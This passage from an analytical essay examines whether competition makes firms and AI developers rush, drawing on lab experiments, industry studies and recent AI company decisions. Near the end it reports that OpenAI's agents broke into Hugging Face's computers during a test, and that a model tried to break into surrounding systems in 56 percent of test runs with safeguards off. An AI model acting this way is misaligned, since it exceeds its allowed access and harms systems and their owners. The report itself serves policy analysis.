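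The researchers later added the 10 percent version, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference was small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation, and barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It may also reflect who took part, since about 69 percent of participants in the 10 percent version were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. When Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

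They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe had about a 70 percent chance if their rival had chosen it in the previous round.

Part of this link may reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than reactions to the rival's last move. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for such differences, the link was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The researchers also caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

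Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy successful strategies. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only stable strategy of the four they considered was to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms can restrain each other if each sees and responds to the other's moves. But the participants were no more cautious at 90 percent than at 60. The simulation fit the data only if players were weakly drawn to success, choosing a strategy that earned 50 points more than the alternative just 62 percent of the time.

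### Whether the players ahead rushed

Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that falling behind led people to choose Unsafe and that being ahead made them more careful. If so, the danger in an AI race would come more from the trailing company than from the leader. Their figures give their conclusion only limited support, because the effect of being ahead depends on what both players did in the previous round.

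The table shows how likely the estimates imply a player is to choose Unsafe when one step ahead of the rival, if the same player would have a 50% chance of choosing it when level.

| Previous round | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 43 percent |
| The player chose Safe and the rival Unsafe | 48 percent |
| The player chose Unsafe and the rival Safe | 54 percent |
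| Both chose Unsafe | 55 percent |

Players who were ahead were significantly more cautious only when both players had just chosen Safe, which happened in a minority of rounds, and even then the evidence is thin. The effect is just significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for each player's first-round choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. There is stronger evidence that the effect of being ahead depends on the player's own last move (p = 0.011). When the researchers estimated one effect for all rounds, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

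That doesn't show that leading made people reckless. Players could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders were often people who favored Unsafe anyway. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

For the same reason, we can conclude little from the finding that race winners chose Unsafe more often than losers. Players moved one step every round, plus half a step each time they chose Unsafe, so the rules alone guaranteed that whoever chose Unsafe more often would win.

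The rules also gave players who were behind a reason to choose Unsafe that an AI company would not have. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 points each round. Fear of falling behind may have influenced these players, but a player without that fear would have made the same choice. A real company that is behind can still cause an accident, and would suffer from it.

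None of these experiments tests whether people hurry when they expect a lead to shrink. An experimenter could test this by giving one player a head start at random and telling both players how quickly it was likely to disappear. Assigning the lead at random would separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player ahead. The closest these experiments come is the random cost in Anderson and colleagues' game, where a low cost is an advantage over rivals. On average, investors with low costs did not hold out for a larger profit, but they didn't know how large their advantage was.

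### From students to companies

These studies can show that competition causes haste, because an experimenter can decide at random who faces a rival or have the same person play with and without one. A rush does not require ambition or hostility, since people hurried against strangers, for small prizes, and without being told that winning mattered for its own sake.

Students in Anderson and colleagues' experiment earned an average of $19.56 per session. The researchers' simulations suggest that a player who held out for the same well-chosen profit at every cost would have earned within one cent a round of the theoretical best. Students therefore had almost no financial reason to work out the finer points of the theory, whereas a company with billions of dollars at stake can afford to hire people who will. The students' departures from the theory's finer predictions are weak evidence that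 companies would depart from them too.

Nobody in these experiments could lose their own money either. Players in the simulated AI race received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £5, part of which they lost if they had a setback. They took as many risks when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, but the head of a company might not be as indifferent to a more probable catastrophe. The prize for winning a real race is also enormous, so it's unclear whether higher stakes would make companies more or less careful.

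A setback also hurt only the player who caused it, as it would under the private liability that Tan proposes. These results therefore do not test Tan's claim that a shared disaster has no effect on the decision. A test of that claim would need setbacks that wipe out both players' earnings.

Companies also have far more time than laboratory subjects. A typical investment decision in the laboratory took less than a minute, while the investment's value changed five times a second. A company can take months over a release, consult its engineers and board, and change its mind. The extra time might prevent some simple errors, such as selling before there was any reason to, but it would not remove the incentive to act before a rival.

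The largest gap in these experiments concerns cooperation. Participants could not talk to each other, and in the investment and clock games they faced new rivals every round, so nobody could build up trust or punish a rival for hurrying. The leading AI companies, by contrast, know each other, meet often and expect to compete for years. The investors also had no existing business for a rival to take. Having such business made late joint adoption stable for the two established firms. Anderson and colleagues left out two-player markets and suggest that people might try to collude in them, as they have in other laboratory games with two sellers. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend testing whether monitoring, commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown can stop players from answering one Unsafe move with another.

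## Evidence from other industries and from science

Researchers can't randomly assign rivals to a hospital or a newspaper, so the effect of rivalry is harder to isolate in real industries than in the laboratory. But the stakes are higher, and the decisions take months or years. Economists have studied when hospitals bought scanners, when drive-in movie theaters opened, when newspapers and disk-drive makers changed technology, and how long biologists worked on a discovery before making it public.

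### Why preemption is hard to see

Suppose a hospital buys a scanner sooner than a similar hospital in another city. It may have feared that a rival would buy one first, but it may also have had more patients who needed scans. It may have expected to attract patients from a rival, which would be worth doing whether or not the rival was about to buy a scanner. Or its doctors may have heard from colleagues elsewhere that the machine works well.

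Some technologies also become more valuable as more people use them, and Hoppe lists this among the influences on when firms adopt. *The Adoption of Offset Presses in the Daily Newspaper Industry* (Genesove 1999) describes a study by the economists Saloner and Shepard, which found that banks installed cash machines faster in states where a few banks dominated the market. Saloner and Shepard's explanation, in which rivalry plays little part, is that each new machine makes a bank's other machines more useful to its customers, and a large bank keeps more of this benefit.

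Comparing markets with many rivals to markets with few doesn't solve the problem, because rivals go where demand is high, and high demand is itself a reason to adopt early. Successful preemption is also hard to detect. If an early entrant scares off a rival, the records show only one firm, as they would if no rival had ever considered the market. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2021) point out in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* that researchers can't easily tell these two cases apart.

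Even a perfect comparison between firms with and without rivals would combine the effects of business stealing and the threat of preemption. In the earlier example of two established firms, the first adoption comes 9.1 years sooner than a common owner would choose. Business stealing accounts for about half of that difference, and the threat of preemption accounts for the rest.

To separate these motives, economists often build a model of the firms' decisions and estimate the costs and profits that best explain the recorded dates. They then recalculate the dates with one motive removed. To remove preemption, for example, they make the firms in the model commit to their dates in advance. The result depends on the model being accurate, because nobody has observed the industry without the motive.

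### Hospitals and drive-in theaters

Philipp Schmidt-Dengler used this method to study American hospitals buying MRI scanners in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI* (2006). He estimated hospitals' costs and profits by comparing adoption dates across markets with different demand and different numbers of competitors. Competition substantially changed both the dates and the hospitals' combined profits. Most of the change came from business stealing, while preemption accounted for a small but statistically significant share.

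By this estimate, the hospitals' timing would have been much the same if each had fixed its date in advance. If AI companies are like these hospitals, much of their hurry comes from hoping to take customers from rivals, and that hurry would remain even if no company feared being beaten to a release.

Gil and colleagues found a larger effect on timing in the spread of drive-in theaters in the United States between 1945 and 1957. Drive-ins became more profitable and cheaper to open over time, so an owner had reason to wait. But somebody else might open a theater nearby first.

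Their test relies on an idea from Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison's study of drug companies. Entering early can deter a rival only in a medium-sized market, because in a small market no rival would enter anyway, and in a large one a rival would enter regardless.

This example puts dollar figures on a simple version of their model. Two firms can each open a theater in a town this year or next year. Opening this year costs an extra $30,000 and earns nothing until next year. A lone theater sells every ticket the town would buy. If there are two, each takes in only a third as much as a lone theater would. Running a theater costs $50,000.

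| Ticket sales of a lone theater | Profit of a lone theater, before the extra cost | Profit of each of two theaters, before the extra cost | Chance that each firm opens early |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $10,000 | −$30,000 | 0 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | −$17,000 | 30 percent |
| $120,000 | $70,000 | −$10,000 | 50 percent |
| $140,000 | $90,000 | −$3,000 | 64 percent |
| $160,000 | $110,000 | $3,000 | 0 |

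A firm with no rival would never open early here, because waiting saves it $30,000 and costs it nothing. In the middle three towns, a firm may open early to keep its rival out. The largest town has room for both firms, so opening early would not keep the rival out, and both wait.

Gil and colleagues measured market size by the share of days warmer than 25 degrees Celsius, since few people go to a drive-in when it's cold. They looked at 1,272 counties that had one or two drive-ins during the period. The chance that a theater had opened before 1950 was highest in counties where 41 percent of days were warm. Compared with the coldest quarter of counties, the chance was about 8 percentage points higher in the second-warmest quarter but only 3 points higher in the warmest. These differences are large, given that only 8.5 percent of the counties had a theater that early.

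Across a wider set of counties, the number of drive-in theaters that eventually opened kept rising with the number of warm days, so the warmest counties weren't simply worse places for a drive-in. This makes preemption a plausible explanation for the early openings in counties with a middling number of warm days, though the evidence comes from only about 108 counties with early theaters. When Gil and colleagues instead counted the years until the first theater opened, the differences between the four groups of counties were not statistically significant.

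Gil and colleagues then estimated a fuller model on 2,571 counties and, to remove preemption, recalculated the openings as if every firm had fixed its plans in advance. In counties of middling profitability, there would have been about half as many theaters around 1950, about a quarter fewer by the mid-1950s, and about the same number in the long run. They say preemption raised the number of early entrants by as much as 50 percent, but if there would have been half as many without it, preemption roughly doubled the number.

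The financial cost was much smaller. In these middling counties, preemption raised the total cost of entry by about 5 percent and lowered a firm's expected value by about 1 percent. In the market-entry example, the threat of preemption reduced the two firms' combined value by about a quarter.

One reason for the difference is that few theaters had opened by 1950, so doubling their number affected few firms. Another may be that the model divides time into periods of two to four years, and each firm has private reasons for or against opening in a given period. A firm therefore can't plan to open a day before its rival, as it could in the market-entry example. If real owners could, the model may understate what they lost.

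### Newspapers and disk drives

In the early 1960s, American newspapers began to replace letterpress printing with offset printing, which gave sharper pictures. About 6 percent of papers used offset in 1964, and two-thirds did by 1977. In 1972, a press for a paper selling between 50,000 and 100,000 copies cost roughly a tenth of the paper's annual revenue and took about two years to install.

Genesove compared 1,232 newspapers that were the only one in their town with 124 in towns where two competed. Large newspapers generally switched to offset presses later, partly because the first ones were too slow for them. A newspaper with ten times the circulation of another switched about six years later.

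Where two newspapers competed, this order reversed. Based on size alone, the smaller paper should have switched about two years before its larger rival, but it switched about four years after, although the estimate narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Genesove sees this as a possible sign of preemption. The smaller paper had more to gain from switching if its rival did not, because its costs were lower and it had more readers to win. But the larger paper probably had more to lose if its rival switched first, which may have made it hurry.

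Genesove found that when one of a town's two papers closed, the survivor became less likely to switch presses, as one would expect if it no longer had a rival to beat. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the smaller papers held back because they expected to close. The number of towns with two competing papers fell by half over the period, and a failing paper has little reason to buy a press that lasts for decades. But if fear of closure had been holding papers back, the survivor should have become more willing to invest.

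This result is weak evidence for preemption. It was significant only at the 13 percent level, and the survivor may have had another reason to wait. It probably picked up many of the closed paper's readers, and larger papers switched later. Genesove measured circulation in 1960, before the closures, so his estimates do not account for any such growth. Based on size alone, a paper that doubled its circulation would be expected to switch about 1.7 years later.

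Genesove also found that once one of two rival newspapers had switched, the other became much less likely to do so. That fits preemption, but it also fits Reinganum's model, where the second firm gains less from adopting even when both dates are fixed in advance. A better test is whether the first of two rivals switched sooner than a similar newspaper with no rival. Genesove found no sign that it did, though he couldn't rule out that it switched nine months sooner.

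Disk-drive makers, by contrast, moved late even when they had good reason to preempt their rivals. Between 1981 and 1998, the usual drive in a desktop computer shrank from 5.25 inches to 3.5. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) studied why established makers of the older drives were slow to introduce the newer ones. Across several such changes of size, only about half of the established companies ever made the next size of drive, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

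Igami considered three influences on established companies. Their new drives would take sales from their old ones, which economists call cannibalization. They might find launching a new product harder or easier than newcomers would. And they might want to launch early to preempt others. Igami estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes and what it cost to make the drives and to launch a new one, then simulated the industry with companies ignoring each influence in turn.

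Cannibalization explained at least 51 percent of the gap between established companies and newcomers. The other two influences narrowed the gap. Established companies could launch a new drive more cheaply than newcomers, and Igami found that they had strong preemptive motives. Without those motives, they would be expected to fall further behind.

So a company can launch late even when it is hurrying. Someone who looked only at the launch dates would have wrongly concluded that the established companies had little fear of being beaten.

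Igami also simulated government policies. Giving innovators broad patents sometimes made society better off, but by saving the cost of excessive entry and innovation rather than by encouraging innovation. But Igami found it difficult to design a policy that improved on the industry's outcome without one. The companies' haste may therefore have harmed society less than it harmed them.

### Protein structures finished faster and worse

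Studies of adoption dates provide little evidence about quality. A newspaper that bought its press too early paid too much, but the press still worked. The best evidence that fear of being beaten leads to worse work comes from structural biology, where scientists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

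The archive suits this question because it records standard measures of how well scientists carried out each project. One is resolution, the size of the smallest detail the experiment could detect. The archive also records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure. Hill and Stein used the time between the two dates to measure how long the team let the project mature.

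Structural biologists usually work in secret, much like the researchers in Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, who may be scooped. Hill and Stein add that the most valuable projects attract the most competitors, which would lead scientists to rush their most important work the most. To test this, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the protein's species. They called this prediction the structure's potential.

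They then compared structures with potential near the top of the range to those near the bottom. Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other to finish the high-potential structures. Scientists finished these structures about two and a half months faster, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move a structure of median quality to about the 24th percentile.

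Quality might also be lower because important proteins are harder to work with. But when Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each protein, a good indicator of difficulty, the estimated fall in quality shrank by only about a tenth. When they compared projects by the same lead scientist, the fall in quality was still about half a standard deviation, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. So careless scientists choosing popular proteins can't fully explain the results.

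The main comparison used scientists with less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded groups called structural-genomics consortia have tried to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Their purpose is to share data, and only 19 percent of their structures led to a published paper, compared with 83 percent for other scientists. If important proteins were simply harder to work on, the consortia should have had the same trouble with them.

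The consortia spent slightly longer on structures with high potential, while other scientists spent less time on them. Relative to the consortia, competition cut the time other scientists took to finish these structures by more than four months, or about 20 percent, and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations. For structures with little potential, the two groups' work was similar in quality.

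The quality of the consortia's work also fell somewhat as potential rose. This may be because important proteins are harder in ways the records don't capture. But the consortia may also have felt some pressure to be first, in which case the estimate of 0.4 is too low. Hill and Stein treat the estimate as conservative.

Hill and Stein had less success measuring the effect of a race directly. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their work was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which isn't recorded, rather than to whether a rival later appears. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species because of their medical uses. The resulting estimate implies that a race that was sure to happen would shorten a project by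 more than five years. The average project lasted less than two, so the estimate supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

A survey experiment came closer to a direct test. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that this was very unlikely. Those with a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others.

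The scientists with a likely rival also planned fewer checks, but only by 3.4 percent. They planned 5 to 10 percent fewer of the most important ones, such as repeating the main experiment. If these answers are honest, much of the time saved would come from working harder or putting other projects aside, which needn't make the work worse. But scientists may not want to admit to cutting corners, and only about one in ten of those contacted completed the survey.

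Hill and Stein put the same questions to researchers in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. In every field, researchers said they would finish sooner if they had a likely rival. Structural biologists stood out in expecting a much greater risk of competition on important projects than on lesser ones. They have a well-defined list of unsolved problems and broadly agree on which matter most. AI companies also tend to agree on which capabilities would be most valuable.

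### Whether anyone can repair hurried work

Rushed work does less harm if somebody can easily improve it later. Hill and Stein give the example of a naturalist who publishes a survey of birds after covering only half of the species. Someone else can add the rest without repeating anything. A poor protein structure, by contrast, has to be redone from the start. Suppose a scientist could produce a good structure in a year, but rushes and produces a poor one in six months. Anyone who wants the good structure must then spend the full year, so together they take 18 months over work that should have taken 12.

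Other scientists eventually replaced many of the poor structures, closing about 75 percent of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. Improved versions took an average of 3.1 years to appear. The delay can affect medicine, since designing a drug around a protein usually requires a finely detailed structure. More than a third of the structures from scientists outside the consortia fell short of the usual standard for drug design.

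Hill and Stein estimate that repeating the work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The lowest estimate includes only repeats that fully improved on the original. The highest includes every repeated structure, some of which scientists would probably have produced anyway as their equipment improved.

An AI developer can sometimes improve a released model easily, as the second naturalist could improve the survey. A fault that requires retraining the model is harder to fix, like a poor protein structure. If the fault causes a serious accident, no later version can undo the harm.

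In the early days of structural biology, scientists had an informal way to prevent this waste. A scientist who had grown crystals of a protein, usually the most uncertain step in working out its structure, could announce it, and others would leave that protein alone. The scientist could then finish without fear of losing credit. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists now keep their projects secret.

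Hill and Stein suggest reviving the idea where the uncertainty comes early and careful work comes later. In AI, the first company to develop a capability would be allowed to test it while rivals held back. That would be hard to arrange, because rivals would have to give up the chance to sell it themselves, and the company might use the time to extend its lead.

### What being first is worth

How much a firm should hurry depends on how much it would lose by coming second. In structural biology, that loss is smaller than the rush to be first might suggest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a structure received 21 percent fewer citations. In an earlier version (2023), they reported that these teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, and concluded that the contests are not winner-take-all.

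Even a loss of this size can justify some haste. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 1 percent more valuable, and being beaten would reduce its value by 21 percent. The scientist should publish now if the chance of being beaten during that month is above about 5 percent. If being beaten made the paper worthless, the threshold would be only about 1 percent. Some journals have promised to treat papers from beaten teams the same as any others, which should raise the 5 percent threshold. Such promises are a modest version of the prize-sharing that Tan proposes for AI.

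Business history also suggests that being first is often worth less than people assume. In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers failed, and the companies that became early market leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Previous studies made pioneers look more successful, partly because they left out companies that no longer existed.

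These figures weaken the claim that whoever comes first will keep the market, and a developer that believes this claim will test less than it should. They don't prove that the pioneers were wrong to go first, because a company may reasonably take a chance on a new market that will probably fail. The long gap also means that most pioneers weren't in a close race with the companies that eventually overtook them, so the study is weak evidence about the value of a lead of a few months.

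### How large the effects are

Preemption, or the fear of a rival more generally, had very different effects in these settings.

| Setting | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals buying MRI scanners | Preemption as a share of the total effect of competition | Significant but small |
| Drive-in theaters in counties of middling profitability | Firms that can influence each other and firms that precommit | About twice as many theaters around 1950, with entry costs 5 percent higher and firms worth 1 percent less |
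| Newspapers | The first of two rivals to switch and a similar paper with no rival | No clear difference in timing |
| Disk drives | Established companies and newcomers | Strong preemptive motives, but established companies still about two years later |
| Protein structures | Structures with high and low potential, relative to the consortia | More than four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse |
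| Survey of structural biologists | A likely rival and an unlikely one | Six months faster, with 3.4 percent fewer checks |

The effect on timing was largest for the early drive-ins, but the most serious consequences were in structural biology. This is partly because a rival team takes credit for a structure mainly by finishing first, so nearly all of the pressure on a scientist is fear of being beaten. By contrast, much of the pressure on a hospital has nothing to do with who buys a scanner first, because it can lose patients to a competitor either way.

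Bigger prizes led to more haste in work on protein structures, where important projects attracted more competitors. Among drive-in theaters, however, the effect of preemption almost disappeared in the most profitable counties, because opening early couldn't keep other theaters out. A large AI market with room for several companies could be like those counties. The companies would still compete for customers, but none would gain much by releasing a model early to discourage the others.

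None of these studies compares the same industry with and without visible progress, so they provide only indirect evidence about secrecy. In Gil and colleagues' model, preemption works because a rival can see that a theater has opened and decide to stay away. Secrecy may weaken the incentive to undercut a rival, as Hopenhayn and Squintani argue, but structural biologists still hurry even though they can't see each other's work, because they suspect that a rival exists.

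The effect of the number of rivals is also hard to separate from the other differences between these settings. Where two newspapers competed, the first to switch did not do so noticeably early, while scientists who expected competition planned to finish in about two-thirds of the usual time. But a newspaper that switched second could still sell papers, and a press took two years to install even if its owner hurried. The best evidence that the number of rivals matters is the history of structural biology, where scientists respected each other's claims while the field was small and stopped once it became crowded.

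## What AI companies have done when rivals were close

Structural biologists hurried because somebody might be working on the same protein, but the leading AI companies know who their rivals are and can partly measure their own lead. Over the past few years, these companies have held back in several cases and appear to have rushed in several others.

### How long an AI lead lasts

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models, which companies run on their own computers, over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers test an open model and then look up when closed models first performed equally well. The research group Epoch AI lists several such estimates in *Open-weight models*, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lead in hacking and other cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

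| Estimate | Skill measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The lead is short, but these figures don't show it shrinking steadily, and they depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

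A four-month gap means that a rival moving at its present speed would catch up in four months if the leading company stopped improving, not that the rival will take the lead by then. Even that may be too pessimistic, because the companies behind may be keeping up partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), a possibility Epoch AI has raised. If they are, releasing a model helps them catch up, so a company that rushed out a release to use its lead would also shorten that lead.

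Closed developers' leads over each other are harder to measure, because outsiders can usually test only released models. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released, but she gives no figure in months. Two companies that look level to their customers may have unreleased models of very different capability, and neither can be sure which of them is ahead.

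### Whether testing fits inside the lead

OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. It launched its 2026 model Astra on September 3, 27 days after deciding on August 7 that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Much of the testing took place before August 7, so the 27 days were the extra delay rather than the length of the whole process.

A four-week delay would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead. Six months of testing would use up most or all of the lead over open models by any of these estimates. Even a short delay carries some risk against a closed rival that is already level. If the chance of being overtaken is 10 percent a month, waiting 27 days gives a rival about a 9 percent chance of going first. That is a small risk to take to fix a serious fault, unless coming second is worth very little.

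### Google's Bard and OpenAI's shorter tests

Google's chatbot Bard is the best-known early case of haste. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a similar system but had not opened it to the general public. Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Google's publicity for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

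Google opened Bard to the public on March 21. Bloomberg reported in April that one employee who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar". It also reported that the head of Google's AI ethics reviews had overruled her team's finding that Bard was not ready. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

Google was rushing mostly to catch up. It had held its technology back until a rival launched first, as an established company may do when a new product threatens its old one. From then on, it could lose search business whether or not anyone else was about to launch. Only the timing of the announcement, a day before Microsoft's, looks like preemption, and Google could announce Bard without releasing it.

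OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported two months later that the safety team had to squeeze its tests into about a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

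That reply is partly reasonable, since a computer can run in an hour tests that used to take a team a week. But automated tests check for problems somebody has already thought of, and they might not have found what the GPT-4 tester described. AI has no archive like the one Hill and Stein used to measure the quality of rushed work, so the shorter tests are evidence of haste but don't show how much harm it did.

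These reports also don't establish why OpenAI chose its launch dates. It may have wanted to get ahead of Google, or it may have set the dates for other reasons and then refused to move them.

### A rival's launch that did not start a rush

In July 2025, OpenAI was about to release its first open-weight model in years. On July 11, the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open model. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed OpenAI's release indefinitely to run more safety tests. According to AI News, OpenAI had planned to release the model the following week. It came out on August 5, about three weeks late.

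Altman's reason for the delay was that a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) also records this reason. Waiting therefore has option value, though less for a model the company could withdraw.

Moonshot's launch may have made it easier for OpenAI to wait. Moonshot had already received the attention that comes with going first, so OpenAI had less to lose by spending three more weeks on tests. Alternatively, OpenAI may have wanted time to improve a model that would otherwise have compared badly with Moonshot's. The dates are consistent with either explanation.

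### Promises that depend on rivals

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei joined Hassabis in favoring a pause by every competitor. Fudenberg and Koh record that he also said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A month later, Anthropic, his company, changed its rules in line with that view.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that under earlier versions Anthropic committed to pause if it reached a new level of capability before it had the required safeguards. The version of February 24, 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. In the July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections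 would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The new commitments apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
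| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | Delay if necessary until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| A competitor is close, and its safety measures are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing |

Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead. If it meant three months, and rivals kept going at full speed, a company nine months ahead could delay for six months, but one four months ahead could delay for only one. So the commitment is strongest when a company risks least by waiting, and it lapses as the lead shrinks. It also doesn't cover the situation where the theory predicts the most pressure to rush, which is when a careless rival is close behind.

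The need for evidence weakens the commitment further. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If rivals keep their best models secret, Anthropic can rarely have clear evidence that none of them is close.

This is the most explicit case of a company tying its caution to the size of its lead, but it doesn't show that the company released anything early. Anthropic relaxed the rule because it feared that a careful developer would pause while careless ones continued, though it wrote that this had not yet happened.

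The old commitment was also weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who takes significant responsibility for the change, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was to blame for people thinking otherwise. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, but that freedom can't reassure a rival that it will pause.

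OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, in April 2025. The company said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's clause takes effect after a rival has released something, when OpenAI can no longer go first. The clause could discourage a rush, because a rival gains less from a reckless release if others will respond quickly. A threat to answer a breach has the same effect in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Anthropic's commitment can lapse as soon as the company believes a rival is about to catch up. That is closer to preemption, because the expectation alone is enough to end the delay.

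Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) that "all of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives", and that they created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

In a dispute at about the same time, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of them. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Anthropic lost that business because of its terms, so moving earlier would not have saved it. But its app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts, so the refusal may also have won it customers.

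### Delays at the government's request

In mid-2026, companies limited early access to some new models at the American government's request. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that he supported clear regulation but that it was hard to build with "a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that companies might game any benchmark the rules relied on.

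These limits show that a company will accept a delay when an outside authority asks for one, but not whether it would have waited unasked. The effect of a delay on a race depends on who else has to wait. If every company with a model of a certain strength must delay it by a month, none of them loses its place, but if officials ask one company to wait and let another go ahead, the first loses part of its lead. By August, companies were going through a voluntary federal review, but its details were not public, so a company could not easily tell whether its rivals would face the same wait.

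### OpenAI slows Astra while Anthropic continues

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The break-in began the clearest case of a company slowing down while a close rival did not.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Says Astra may have "critical" hacking abilities and slows its release | |
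| August 14 | | Says its own safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| August 18 | Discloses a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | |
| August 28 | Restarts a large run that it had paused | |
| September 1 to 3 | Announces Astra's safeguards, then launches it to a limited set of organizations | Releases updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models |

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. Before restarting work, it isolated training systems from the internet and from one another. It also extended its monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some training for Astra was still on hold when the company announced these measures.

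In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra reached the critical level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The company also tested Astra and its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a scenario based on the Hugging Face incident. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest that its safety work had some benefit and that it did not simply hold back a finished model.

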